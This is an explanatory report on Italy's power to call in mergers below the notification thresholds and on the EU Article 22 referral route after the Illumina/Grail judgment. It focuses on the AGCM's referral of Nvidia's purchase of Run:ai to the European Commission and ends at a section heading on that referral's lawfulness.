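# Italy's power to call in below-threshold mergers and its use against AI deals

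## Why could large companies buy start-ups without a merger review?

Merger control is the part of competition law that lets a public authority review a takeover, usually before it closes, and approve it, attach conditions or forbid it. In most of Europe, companies must report a deal only if their sales exceed set amounts. Some countries have added a *call-in power*, which lets the competition authority require companies to report a deal below those amounts. Italy's authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), gained this power in August 2022. In 2024 it called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an AI software company, and referred the case to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which reviews the largest mergers. The Commission cleared the purchase, but Nvidia still challenged the referral in court.

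Powers like Italy's exist because the usual way of choosing which mergers to review has a hole in it.

### Turnover thresholds and the deals they miss

Authorities cannot examine every sale of a company, and most sales do not harm competition, so merger law needs a filter. The usual one is turnover, a company's annual revenue from sales. Turnover is practical because the figure is already in the accounts, and buyer, seller and authority will nearly always interpret it the same way. Schwager (2024), in *Illumina & GRAIL v/ Commission*, a presentation by the head of a unit in the Commission's competition department, lists countries with other filters: Germany and Austria have thresholds for the size of the deal, and Spain and Portugal have thresholds for market share. Market share is especially open to dispute because somebody must first define the market.

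The EU Merger Regulation (Regulation 139/2004) sets the EU's own thresholds, which the Court of Justice of the European Union reproduces in *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2024), a ruling on the limits of EU merger review. Companies must notify the Commission of a merger if their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in EU turnover. An alternative test uses lower figures for companies with sales in at least three member states, but it still requires at least two companies to have more than €100 million each in EU turnover. Neither test applies if each company earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

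Large companies could buy start-ups without an EU merger review because the rules require at least two of the companies involved to have significant sales in the EU. Suppose a company with €100 billion in worldwide sales pays €10 billion for a start-up that has yet to sell anything. Their combined sales are twenty times the worldwide threshold, but the deal doesn't meet the EU sales threshold because only one of them has any sales there. The purchase price makes no difference. National authorities apply their own thresholds to smaller deals, but a company without revenue can fall below those too.

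A start-up of this kind may still matter a great deal to competition. It may have spent years and a lot of investors' money developing a drug or software that will one day take customers from the buyer. Turnover measures only past sales, while the competition worth protecting here depends on what the start-up might sell later. According to Schwager, the Commission's 2016 evaluation of its merger rules found that some acquisitions of innovative start-ups with little or no turnover escaped review at both EU and national level.

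Regulators most feared *killer acquisitions*. XM's *Illumina wins Grail battle in blow to EU merger power* describes these as big companies buying start-ups to shut them down, and identifies technology and pharmaceuticals as the sectors of most concern. The buyer removes a future rival before any competition between them shows up in sales figures.

### How a member state hands a merger to the Commission

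Under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, one or more member states may ask the Commission to examine a merger below the EU thresholds. This request, called an *Article 22 referral*, is the only way under the regulation that such a merger can reach the Commission against the companies' wishes. The Commission cannot open the case on its own initiative, but it may write to member states to invite a referral.

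The merger must affect trade between member states and threaten to significantly affect competition within the territory of the state or states making the request. If France makes a request, for example, it has to point to a threat to competition in France, not just elsewhere in Europe.

The requesting state has 15 working days to make its request. If national law requires a notification, the period runs from the date of that notification. If not, it runs from the date the merger was "otherwise made known to the Member State concerned", in the English text that Schwager reproduces. This wording is vague for a deadline, because a press release makes a merger publicly known but gives an authority little basis for judging the two conditions.

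Once a request arrives, the Commission informs the companies and the other member states, which then have 15 working days to join. National review periods pause in the meantime. After the deadline for joining, the Commission has ten working days to decide whether both conditions are met. If it makes no decision in that time, the law treats it as having accepted the request. States that made or joined the request may no longer apply their own competition law to the merger, but other states still may, so the companies can face more than one review.

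Once the Commission informs the companies of the request, they may not close the deal until the Commission has either rejected the request or cleared the merger. This applies even if they had no duty to file the merger anywhere, but not if they had already closed the deal by the time they were informed.

### The 2021 policy and the Grail takeover

For years the Commission used Article 22 sparingly. Before 2021, according to the law firm Milbank, it permitted a referral only if the requesting state could review the merger under its own rules or had no merger control at all. On 11 September 2020 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, announced that the Commission would also accept requests from states whose merger-control thresholds the deal did not reach. The Commission published guidance to put this change into effect on 31 March 2021. In practice, it could now review a merger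 of any size without any change to the thresholds.

Nine days after Vestager's announcement, Illumina, a US genetic sequencing company, agreed to buy Grail, a US developer of blood tests for early cancer detection, for $7.1 billion. Illumina had founded Grail and spun it off in 2016, as Foo reported for the news agency Reuters. Grail had no turnover in the EU or anywhere else, so the companies notified neither the Commission nor any national authority in Europe.

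The Commission received a complaint about the deal in December 2020. On 19 February 2021 it wrote to the member states, explaining why it thought the deal met the conditions of Article 22 and inviting them to refer it. France did so on 9 March. According to France's Autorité de la concurrence, Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request. Iceland and Norway are outside the EU, but the agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA) allows them to join a member state's request. None of the six countries could have reviewed the deal under its own law. The Commission accepted all the requests on 19 April.

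Whether France acted in time depended on when the 15 working days began. Illumina and Grail had announced their deal in September 2020, almost six months before France acted. The Commission counted from its own letter of February 2021, so France met the deadline.

Grail was an odd test case for concerns about killer acquisitions. Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that acted for Illumina, classes the deal as vertical, meaning that the buyer and target operate at different stages of a supply chain. Illumina sells sequencing technology that developers of cancer tests need. The natural worry is that it would favour Grail over rival test developers, rather than that it would pay $7.1 billion to close Grail down. The thresholds therefore missed more kinds of deals than the term "killer acquisitions" suggests. The Commission also used its new policy on a few other deals, including the chip company Qualcomm's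 planned purchase of Autotalks, which makes chips for vehicle communications. Member states referred that deal to the Commission in August 2023, according to Better Regulation.

Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021, while the Commission was still examining it, and kept Grail's business separate from its own. The Commission later prohibited the merger, ordered Illumina to undo it and fined the company for closing too early. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright puts the fine at €432 million.

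Meanwhile, Illumina had sued over the referral itself. The General Court, the EU's second-highest court, dismissed the whole action in July 2022 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022). It relied on the phrase "any concentration" in Article 22 ("concentration" is the EU's legal term for a merger) and on the regulation's preamble, which calls the referral rules a "corrective mechanism". The court read this to mean that referrals exist to catch mergers that the thresholds miss. It added that mergers below the EU thresholds fall to the member states by default, so a state can always refer one, whatever its national law provides. Illumina and Grail appealed.

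### The judgment of 3 September 2024

In the *Illumina judgment*, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed the ruling and annulled the Commission's decisions to accept the referrals. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on joined cases C-611/22 P and C-625/22 P, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), the Commission may neither encourage nor accept referrals from national authorities that have no power to examine the merger under their own national law.

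The Commission had argued that the text of Article 22 was clear and that "any concentration" meant every concentration. The Court of Justice of the European Union found the wording too brief and general to be decisive, so it looked to the article's history, context and purpose.

Article 22 is nicknamed the "Dutch clause" because the Netherlands had no merger control when the EU adopted its first merger regulation in 1989, and wanted the Commission to be able to review mergers that did harm on Dutch territory. Later amendments added a second purpose, the *one-stop shop*, which lets the Commission examine a merger that companies would otherwise have to file in several countries. The Court found no sign in the drafting papers that lawmakers had meant Article 22 to make up for rigid thresholds, and they had known in 1989 that some harmful mergers would escape the Commission wherever they set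 them. The Court read the words "corrective mechanism" as referring to the division of cases between the Commission and national authorities. Lawmakers had added that passage in 2004 in response to complaints about multiple filings.

History alone might not have been enough, because a clause can permit a use that nobody planned in 1989. The Court also conceded that most of the neighbouring provisions the General Court had examined favoured neither side. Two points of context are stronger evidence. When the Commission takes a case under Article 22, its review replaces the one that the requesting state would have carried out, and the Court reasoned that the Commission cannot replace a review that the state's own law rules out, notably because the merger is below its thresholds. The preamble also provides that other member states "also competent" to examine a merger may join a request, which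 makes little sense unless the first state has to be competent too.

The Court also relied on predictability. It gave thresholds "cardinal importance" because companies must be able to work out easily whether their deal needs a review, which authority will conduct it and when they can expect a decision. The 2021 policy removed that predictability. The Commission had suggested that worried companies could informally notify every national authority in the EU and the EEA, but the Court considered this incompatible with the regulation's aim of efficiency. It is hard to disagree, since companies would have had to contact every authority even when no review was needed.

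The last argument concerned *institutional balance*, the principle that each EU institution must respect the powers of the others. The regulation already has a procedure for changing some of its thresholds, in which the Commission proposes a change and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides by qualified majority. The Commission had in effect widened its own jurisdiction by reading Article 22 broadly, without using this procedure. The Court held that if turnover thresholds no longer catch the mergers they should, only the EU legislature may revise them or add a safeguard mechanism.

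The Court still accepted that a system based on turnover cannot, by definition, cover every problematic merger, and it mentioned innovative companies with little or no revenue. It pointed to two remedies outside Article 22. Member states may lower their own turnover thresholds. National authorities may also use the ban on abuse of a dominant position against a merger that nobody had to notify, as the Court had confirmed in its 2023 *Towercast* ruling. The second remedy applies only to buyers that are already dominant, so it doesn't cover many large companies.

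### The aftermath, and an AI deal that got away

On 6 September 2024 the Commission withdrew its other decisions in the Illumina case, including the fine. By then Illumina had already spun Grail off again, in June. The Commission also withdrew the 2021 guidance, as the law firm Weil notes.

The judgment affected an AI deal within two weeks. Microsoft had hired staff from the AI start-up Inflection and acquired some of its assets, and seven member states had asked the Commission to review the arrangement under Article 22. The Commission had until 19 September to decide. All seven withdrew their requests, according to the Commission statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, said it withdrew because the deal did not meet the Dutch thresholds and ACM had no power to assess deals below them.

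The Commission then closed the matter without a decision, so it never ruled on whether the deal harmed competition. The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024) reported that the Commission still maintained that the agreements were a merger in the legal sense, because they changed the structure of the market and moved what remained of Inflection into a different business. Even so, and although seven countries had asked for a review, the Commission could not proceed.

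Once the Commission could no longer use its own route, it turned to countries whose laws cover more mergers. Schwager's presentation, given seven weeks after the judgment, describes relying on member states, including their call-in powers, as the medium-term policy. MLex's *Illumina’s EU court win sees judges stand up for dealmakers’ rights* lists eight countries with such powers: Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden.

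The Court's reasoning gives grounds both for and against accepting referrals based on a call-in power. The Court required that national law not exclude the authority's competence, and a law that lets an authority call in small mergers does not exclude it. The judges also observed that Article 22 could apply to a country whose merger rules impose no duty to notify, as was true of the United Kingdom when it was a member. But they wanted companies to be able to tell easily, from fixed figures, whether their merger would be reviewed, and a company cannot tell from such figures whether an authority will use its discretion. Weil points out that the Court did not expressly consider referrals based on a call-in power, which left open whether a discretion to call in a merger counts as national jurisdiction over it.

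## When can Italy call in a merger, and how often has it done so?

Under Italian law, the AGCM can call in a merger only if the deal passes a size test, it poses concrete risks to competition in Italy, and no more than six months have passed since it closed. Companies can check the size test and the time limit against fixed facts, but assessing the risk to competition takes judgement.

Parliament created the power in Article 32 of Law 118/2022, which added paragraph 1-bis to Article 16 of Italy's competition act, Law 287/1990. It took effect on 27 August 2022, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm noted in *Recent innovations in Italian competition law* (2022). According to the AGCM's *Below-threshold mergers*, the aim was to stop potentially harmful deals from escaping review.

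### Size and timing

Companies must notify a merger that meets both of the turnover tests already in Article 16, known as the ordinary thresholds. For 2026, the companies' combined turnover in Italy must exceed €595 million, and at least two of them must each have more than €36 million there, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. The AGCM updates both figures every year in line with a measure of inflation, according to a footnote in the English translation of its guidance, the *Notice on the enforcement of Article 16(1-bis) of Law 287* (2024).

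The AGCM can call in a merger that meets only one of these tests. It can also call in one that meets neither if the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion.

Suppose a buyer with €700 million of Italian turnover acquires a start-up that has none. The deal meets the combined test but fails the individual test, because only the buyer has more than €36 million in Italy. The buyer does not have to notify the deal, but it is large enough for the AGCM to call in. If the buyer had only €500 million in Italy, the deal would fail both tests, and the AGCM could call it in only if it met the worldwide turnover threshold.

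A merger can also satisfy the size condition by meeting only the individual test. Two Italian companies with sales of €40 million each are far below the combined figure, but each exceeds €36 million, so the AGCM can call in their merger. A buyer with more than €5 billion in worldwide sales satisfies the size condition by itself, even if the target has never sold anything.

The six months run from completion, which the AGCM takes to be the moment when the buyer gains control. If a deal has several steps, the period starts when the companies sign the final contract or when control passes. The AGCM can send a request before completion, but a buyer may also have run its new subsidiary for almost six months before one arrives.

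### What counts as a concrete risk

Under Article 16(1-bis), the AGCM can call in a merger only if it poses concrete risks to competition in the national market or a substantial part of it. The AGCM must also consider any harm to the development and spread of small companies with innovative strategies. The law gives no further detail, so companies have to turn to the AGCM's *Comunicazione relativa all’applicazione dell’articolo 16, comma 1-bis* (2024), a notice on how it will use the power. The AGCM issued its first notice in December 2022, replaced it in February 2024 and amended the replacement in August 2026.

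For a horizontal merger, meaning one between competitors, the AGCM is unlikely to demand notification if the companies' combined market share will be below 25%. With a larger share, they may still be able to rely on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of how concentrated a market is. To calculate it, one squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market with ten equal companies scores 1,000. The AGCM looks at the HHI after the merger and at the *delta*, the amount by which the merger raises it. Unless there are special circumstances, it is unlikely to find a concrete risk at these levels:

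| HHI after the merger | Delta |
|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | Any |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | Below 250 |
| Above 2,000 | Below 150 |

The delta is twice the product of the merging companies' shares. If their shares are *a* and *b*, they contribute *a*² + *b*² to the index before the merger and (*a* + *b*)² after it, a difference of 2*ab*.

In a market with an HHI of 1,800 after the merger, combining companies with shares of 20% and 6% raises the index by 2 × 20 × 6 = 240. This is just under the limit of 250, so a call-in is unlikely even though their combined share is 26%. If the smaller company has 7%, the increase is 280, which is above the limit, but the AGCM would still need to find a concrete risk before it could call in the merger. In a market with an HHI above 2,000, even an increase of 240 would be too high, because the limit there is 150.

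For companies that do not compete with each other, such as a supplier and its customer, a call-in is unlikely if the merged company will have less than 30% of each affected market and the HHI will be below 2,000.

The HHI is little help with start-ups, because a company without sales will usually have a market share of zero, which makes the delta zero however large the buyer is. If the AGCM relied on the HHI alone, it would miss the same deals that turnover thresholds miss. It therefore reserves the right to consider other factors, especially when turnover is a poor guide to a company's competitive strength. It may consider whether the company is a start-up or recent entrant with significant potential that has yet to earn much revenue, is an important innovator, or is doing potentially important research. It may also consider whether the company owns assets that matter to competition, such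 as data or intellectual property, or supplies key components to other industries. A very high price compared with the target's current turnover can count too, presumably because the buyer must be paying for something other than existing sales.

These factors are sensible, but they make the numbers somewhat less reassuring for buyers. A buyer that knows the market shares can calculate an HHI, but it has no similar way to work out whether the AGCM will consider a target's research potentially important.

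The risk also has to arise in Italy. If the companies have Italian turnover, the AGCM presumes that the merger can have effects there. If none of them does, it looks for some other connection:

- users in Italy, including users of free services
- a head office, factory or laboratory in Italy
- research that could matter to the Italian market, for example because a company has applied for approval of a drug that it could sell there
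- a plan to enter the Italian market, which hiring staff or seeking permits might reveal

Any other significant link also counts. The notice has no separate rule for deals in which only the buyer has Italian turnover, as in the €700 million example, although this is probably common when a large company buys a start-up.

### From request to decision

Companies have no duty to report below-threshold mergers, so the AGCM has to find them. It relies on market intelligence, complaints and its own monitoring, according to Beretta, Setari and colleagues (2026) in *Merger Control 2026*. They are lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, the firm that acted for Illumina. The AGCM can use its investigative powers to establish whether a deal qualifies and can fine companies that do not comply.

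If a deal appears to meet all the conditions, the AGCM asks the companies to notify it of the deal and gives its reasons. They have 30 days to notify. The AGCM may extend this period if they ask well before it ends and explain why, for instance because they want preliminary talks about the filing. Once it has received the notification, the AGCM announces this on its website.

After that, the merger goes through the same review as any other. The AGCM has 30 days from a complete notification to decide whether to open an in-depth (Phase II) investigation. Parliament extended Phase II from 45 to 90 days in 2023, and the AGCM can add up to 30 more, as Beretta and colleagues explain. A called-in merger could therefore take about six months from request to decision, even without an extension of the filing deadline or a pause for missing information. The AGCM can then clear the merger, attach conditions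 or prohibit it.

A company that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, according to Chambers. The AGCM can also fine companies for giving incomplete or false information. In 2025 it imposed a €25,000 fine for this in one merger case, according to its annual report, *Relazione annuale sull’attività svolta* (2026).

A call-in doesn't necessarily delay the deal. Italian law requires companies to notify a merger before closing, but they can generally then close without waiting for clearance. The AGCM may order them to wait when it opens Phase II, though Chambers describes such orders as exceptional. An Article 22 referral, by contrast, stops companies from closing. Under its notice, the AGCM can call in a merger and still refer it to the Commission, as it did with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai.

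### Asking in advance

Companies can ask the AGCM whether it will call in their merger by sending a short filing called a *voluntary communication*. They should send it after agreeing on the essential terms and before closing, or at the latest within two months after closing. The filing covers the deal, the date control passes, the size test the deal meets, the markets involved and any filings in other countries.

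The companies must also give reasons why their merger could affect competition in Italy, so the procedure is a poor fit for a company that sees no problem with its deal and only wants written confirmation. The AGCM tightened the requirement to give reasons in February 2024 to prevent unnecessary filings, according to its annual report on 2024.

On 4 August 2026 the AGCM cut its time to answer a complete communication from 60 days to 30. Under the same decision, the AGCM's *Modifica della “Comunicazione relativa all’applicazione dell’articolo 16, comma 1-bis”* (2026), companies must now describe their competitors' position in the affected markets as well as their own. Both changes apply to communications from 6 August 2026. According to MLex's *Italy tightens deadline for merger call-in decisions* (2026), the aim is to streamline the use of the power.

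A company that tells the AGCM about a merger at the last moment, two months after closing, now gets an answer about three months after closing instead of four. If it tells the AGCM a month before closing, it can have the answer by the time it closes. But the AGCM's 30 days to answer start only when it has all the information, and data on competitors can be hard to get. The notice also has no rule on whether the AGCM may still call in a merger after telling the company that it does not intend to.

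### The record so far

The AGCM has used the power rarely, and mostly in one year. It had called in some mergers within about a year and a half of gaining the power, when the law firm Freshfields published *Italian below-thresholds merger review*, a survey of the first cases. According to the AGCM, it called in seven mergers in 2024 and reviewed 101 in all.

The call-ins then seem to have stopped. Beretta and colleagues found no sign of any in 2025 or the first half of 2026, and the merger chapter of the AGCM's report on 2025 describes none. The AGCM still examined 95 mergers in 2025, compared with 65 to 72 a year between 2019 and 2021 in its *Statistics on activities* (2025).

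The seven call-ins of 2024 covered port logistics, the sterilisation of medical devices, wood-based panels, cement and concrete, chips for data centres, and high-end inertial sensors, which measure motion. Beretta and colleagues report that the AGCM investigated three of them in depth. It cleared two with conditions: a port deal in Genoa involving Ignazio Messina and Terminal San Giorgio, and a cement and concrete deal involving Alpacem and Buzzi Unicem. The companies abandoned the third during the investigation. The data-centre case, Run:ai, went to the Commission.

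The AGCM completed only six in-depth merger reviews in 2024, and three of them were of mergers it had called in. A high share is unsurprising, because the AGCM may call in a merger only if it already sees a concrete risk. Still, the outcomes suggest that it chose its cases with some care. At least two of the seven mergers it called in needed changes before it would clear them, and it could not have reviewed either as a merger without the call-in power.

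Neither of those two is the typical case of a technology giant buying a start-up. Beretta and colleagues point out that a small deal can have a large impact in a narrow local market. For example, two companies may be important competitors in one port even though their sales are modest by national standards. Concern about innovative start-ups was the main argument for powers of this kind, but Italy has so far used its power at least as much in old industries.

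### Has the power made dealmaking less certain?

Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Predictably uncertain* (2025) sets out the business complaint that call-in powers across the EU give dealmakers less certainty, which could slow mergers and economic growth. Beretta and colleagues call Italy's power an "unpredictable but real source of regulatory risk". They argue that the AGCM may not use it often, but when it does, companies may face an in-depth review, have to accept conditions or even give up the deal. They see the most uncertainty for purchases of innovative companies and for deals in concentrated local markets.

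Elisabetta Iossa, one of the AGCM's commissioners, replied in October 2025 that the legal uncertainty feared by industry and lawyers had not come about. According to her figures, reported by Crofts (2025) in *Record shows no legal uncertainty with Italy’s M&A ‘call in’ powers*, the AGCM had received only 19 requests for guidance on whether it might call in a deal, and only ten deals had led to a formal notification. If those ten include all seven from 2024, and there were none in 2025, three date from before 2024. In December, Iossa said the powers were working well, according to Ferrari (2025) in *New EU merger guidance must be evidence-based, Italy’s antitrust commissioner says*.

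Iossa's figures are good evidence that call-ins are rare, but weaker evidence that companies can predict them. The low number of requests may mean that few companies were worried, or that worried companies kept quiet because asking meant explaining in writing how their own deal might affect competition, then waiting up to 60 days for a reply. The figures also leave out any company that dropped or redesigned a deal for fear of a call-in. The critics, too, need evidence of such deals to show that call-in powers slow economic growth.

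The risk of a call-in looks small for most companies, but it is more serious for a large company that wants to buy a promising rival in a concentrated Italian market. That company can check whether its deal meets the size condition and work out when the six months will end, but it has to guess whether the AGCM will see a concrete risk to competition. Since August 2026, it can ask the AGCM and get an answer within 30 days.

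## How did Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai reach the Commission through Italy?

The AGCM called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai in 2024, before the deal had closed, and then asked the Commission to review it. The Commission accepted the case on 31 October and cleared the purchase without conditions on 20 December.

### Why a $700 million deal missed the thresholds

Nvidia designs and sells graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that split a computing task into small pieces and process them at the same time. Engineers first designed them for graphics, but training and running AI models now takes thousands of them, according to the European Union's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a note to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

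Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, makes *GPU orchestration software*, which shares out AI computing work among a customer's GPUs. If a company gives each of its four research teams 25 GPUs, one team may have nothing to run while another has a long queue. Orchestration software can pool all 100 GPUs and give idle ones to the team that needs them, so the company gets more work out of the same hardware.

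Nvidia and Run:ai had worked together since 2020, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia-Run:ai acquisition*. Before the deal, Run:ai's software supported only Nvidia's GPUs, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments*.

CTech's *EU approves Nvidia’s $700M acquisition of Israeli startup Run:ai* puts the price at $700 million, but the EU and Italian merger thresholds count only turnover. Run:ai's revenues were "negligible", according to the Commission's press release on the clearance, which EU Reporter published as *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*. The Italian thresholds at the time required the companies to have a combined national turnover of more than €567 million, and at least two of them to have more than €35 million each, as a merger decision in the AGCM's *Bollettino N. 36*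 (2024) shows. Run:ai was too small to meet the second condition, so the deal fell below the Italian thresholds regardless of Nvidia's sales in Italy.

The deal still met the size condition for a call-in, because Nvidia's worldwide turnover alone exceeds €5 billion.

### From the announcement to the closing

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Nvidia's interest in Run:ai becomes public |
| April 2024 | Nvidia announces the purchase |
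| By 30 September 2024 | The AGCM calls in the deal and receives a notification |
| 30 September 2024 | The AGCM asks the Commission to review the deal |
| 31 October 2024 | The Commission accepts the request |
| 15 November 2024 | The Commission receives its own notification |
| 20 December 2024 | The Commission clears the deal |
| Late December 2024 | Nvidia completes the purchase |

The dates from 30 September to 20 December come from the Commission's press release. Data Center Dynamics' *European Commission approves Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai* dates the first reports to March. The technology site Notebookcheck reported the April announcement and the closing.

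The deal had not closed when the AGCM called it in, so the AGCM's six-month limit had not begun to run. The news agency ANSA still described the deal as a "proposed acquisition" on 31 October, in *EU to assess Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai* (2024).

The press release does not give the date of the call-in or the AGCM's specific reasons for it, only the legal standard of concrete risks to competition. The deal fits several factors in the AGCM's notice. Run:ai was a start-up with little revenue, its software worked with hardware that AI companies depend on, and the $700 million price was very high relative to its sales. Any of these could have led the AGCM to look beyond turnover, but that is an inference from its general policy.

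The AGCM had 15 working days from the Italian notification to make its request. If it met that deadline, which Nvidia disputes, the notification arrived no earlier than 9 September. The request came four weeks after the Illumina judgment and was the first Article 22 referral the Commission accepted after that ruling, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*.

The press release names only Italy as a requesting country, whereas six countries had referred Grail and seven had referred Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection. France had no call-in power, so the Illumina judgment ruled out a French request, even though the French competition authority was already investigating Nvidia.

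### Nvidia loses the right to close early

If the case had stayed in Italy, Nvidia could probably have closed the deal as soon as it had notified the AGCM. Because of the referral, it could not close until the Commission cleared the deal on 20 December, up to twelve weeks after Italy's request. Nvidia also had to prepare a second notification for the Commission.

Italy's request may not have been the only reason for the wait between April and December. The US Department of Justice was also investigating the purchase, according to Wolters Kluwer.

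The Commission considered itself "best placed" to review the deal because of its knowledge and experience of related markets, as Silicon Republic reported in *EU investigates Nvidia acquisition of Run:ai over competition risk*. This is a reasonable case for a referral, since Nvidia sells the same chips across Europe and a review limited to Italy would have covered only a small part of any harm.

### The harm that the Commission looked for

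When the Commission accepted the case, it said that the deal threatened to significantly affect competition. Seven weeks later, after investigating the market, it found no competition concerns. The two statements are compatible because the first was a preliminary view that justified a review.

The Commission examined the markets for discrete data-centre GPUs and for GPU orchestration software. Nvidia and Run:ai did not compete with each other in either market. The possible harm was a *conglomerate effect*, in which a company uses its strength in one product to gain or protect strength in another that customers use alongside it.

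The European Union's note to the OECD sets out how this might have worked:

1. Nvidia makes its GPUs incompatible with the orchestration software of Run:ai's competitors. Customers who need Nvidia's chips then have to use Run:ai.
2. Nvidia makes it hard to use Run:ai with other companies' GPUs. Customers who have come to rely on Run:ai then find it harder to leave Nvidia.

Nvidia would have gained mainly by using the software to protect its position in the chip market. The Commission found that Nvidia was probably dominant in the global market for data-centre GPUs. According to SOMO, a Dutch research group that opposed the deal, the Commission's investigations of this merger and of Nvidia's earlier purchase of Mellanox show that its share had long been above 80 to 90%.

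The Commission also looked into bundling, or selling products together. The Star's *EU watchdog probes potential Nvidia hardware bundling as it scrutinises Run:ai deal* (2024) reported that the Commission asked in a questionnaire whether a company offering both GPUs and orchestration software would have a competitive advantage. Nvidia replied that it had heard no complaints about the deal from customers, partners or competitors. It also promised to make Run:ai's software open source once the regulatory process was over.

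### Why the Commission cleared it

The Commission found that Nvidia would have neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make its GPUs work badly with competing orchestration software. Tools that ensure compatibility were already widely used, and many were open source, according to the European Union's note. Run:ai's competitors confirmed the point about compatibility. Their evidence deserves weight because incompatibility would have hurt them first, so they had good reason to warn the Commission.

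The second step depended on Run:ai becoming hard to replace. The Commission found that Run:ai did not have a significant position in its market, and that customers had enough credible alternatives with similar advanced features and could also build their own software. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said in a statement that other software compatible with Nvidia's hardware would remain available.

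Run:ai's existing product also made the second step less of a threat. It supported only Nvidia's GPUs, so rival chipmakers could lose only the chance that an independent Run:ai would one day support their chips. That chance may have been valuable, but rivals depended on it less because there was a range of alternatives.

The Commission saw a more serious problem of this kind in the chip company Broadcom's purchase of VMware, which makes software for running several virtual computers on one server. There, too, it feared that the buyer would make the software work less well with other companies' hardware, but Broadcom had only one competitor in a component that connects servers to storage. Unlike Nvidia, Broadcom had to promise that other hardware makers would keep their access to VMware's technical interfaces and certification programme before the Commission approved the deal in July 2023.

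The evidence also bears on whether this was a killer acquisition. Wolters Kluwer suggests two possible motives. Nvidia may have wanted technology that would make its chips more attractive, or it may have wanted to eliminate software that let customers manage with fewer chips. The second theory has some logic, since a company that makes better use of 100 GPUs can avoid buying another 20. But closing Run:ai would have achieved little if customers could switch to similar products, and the plan to publish the code suggests that Nvidia didn't intend to suppress it.

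### The groups that wanted a full investigation

On 10 December, ten days before the Commission's deadline, nine civil-society organisations asked it to open a full investigation. They included the AI Now Institute, Foxglove, the Open Markets Institute and SOMO. Their submission, ARTICLE 19's *Nvidia / Run:ai* (2024), raised both concerns the Commission was examining: that Nvidia would keep Run:ai's software from rival chipmakers, and that it would tie or bundle the software with its GPUs. The rivals they had in mind included AMD and Intel, as well as Amazon, Google and Meta, which were developing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia.

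The groups' main precedent was CUDA, Nvidia's software toolkit for writing programs that run on its GPUs. Developers treat CUDA as a standard in AI, but it does not work with competing chips, so customers who switch chips may have to switch software as well. The groups feared that Run:ai would become another barrier to switching. They pointed to CoreWeave, a cloud company that had used Nvidia's chips and CUDA for years and had recently decided to use Run:ai too.

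The comparison shows how software can protect a chipmaker, but Run:ai was in a much weaker position than CUDA because it had many competitors and CUDA was already an industry standard. CoreWeave's decision is also weak evidence of bundling. A customer may choose three products from related companies because they work well together.

The groups had a stronger argument about Nvidia's open-source promise. They argued that companies can attach restrictions to "open" software, such as a ban on using it to develop a competing product, or can close off access later. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions, so it did not make the promise binding. That matters less because the press release gives other reasons for the clearance: the compatibility tools, Run:ai's modest position and the alternatives to it.

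Bundling is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because Nvidia could leave its chips fully compatible with other software and still offer a discount to customers who also took Run:ai. The press release discusses compatibility at length but does not discuss bundling separately. The availability of other software only partly answers the concern, since a large enough discount might draw customers away from it.

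In their submission, the groups also objected to the whole AI industry's dependence on one supplier, which they said raised costs for European customers and exposed Europe to coercion and supply disruption. But that dependence existed before the deal and would have continued even if the Commission had blocked the deal. A merger review can address only what the merger changes, and on the evidence about Run:ai, that change looked small.

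The Commission decided on the last of the 25 working days it has for a first-phase review, and did not open the in-depth investigation the groups wanted. ARTICLE 19 said in *European Commission* that it deeply regretted the decision.

### Has Italy called in any other AI deal?

Run:ai is the only AI deal that the AGCM is known to have called in or referred to the Commission. It is also the only AI example of the power in Beretta and colleagues' July 2026 guide. In its report on 2025, the AGCM describes merger cases in banking, gas and the wholesale supply of medicines, but none in AI.

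The AGCM remained interested in AI. The same report describes its abuse-of-dominance case against Meta, whose contract terms shut competitors of its Meta AI chatbot out of WhatsApp. The AGCM ordered Meta to suspend this conduct in Italy while the investigation continued.

In September 2026, Nvidia announced a much larger purchase, a $12.9 billion deal for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data (Euronews, *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*, 2026). The US Department of Justice is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), which mentions no Italian call-in or referral.

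The AGCM would still have time to act, since Nvidia doesn't expect to close the Hugging Face deal until the first half of 2027. Nvidia's turnover again meets the size condition, and any Italian users of Hugging Face's platform would link the deal to Italy, but the AGCM would have to identify a concrete risk to competition there. If Hugging Face's turnover is high enough for the deal to meet the ordinary Italian thresholds or the EU ones, Nvidia will have to notify it without a call-in.

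## Was the Run:ai referral lawful?

Nvidia's challenge to the referral was still pending in June 2026. The Commission probably has the better argument on whether Italy had the power to refer the deal, given the reasoning in the Illumina judgment. Nvidia has a good argument that companies could not easily predict the referral, and a more technical one that Italy referred the deal too late.

### What Nvidia asked the court to do

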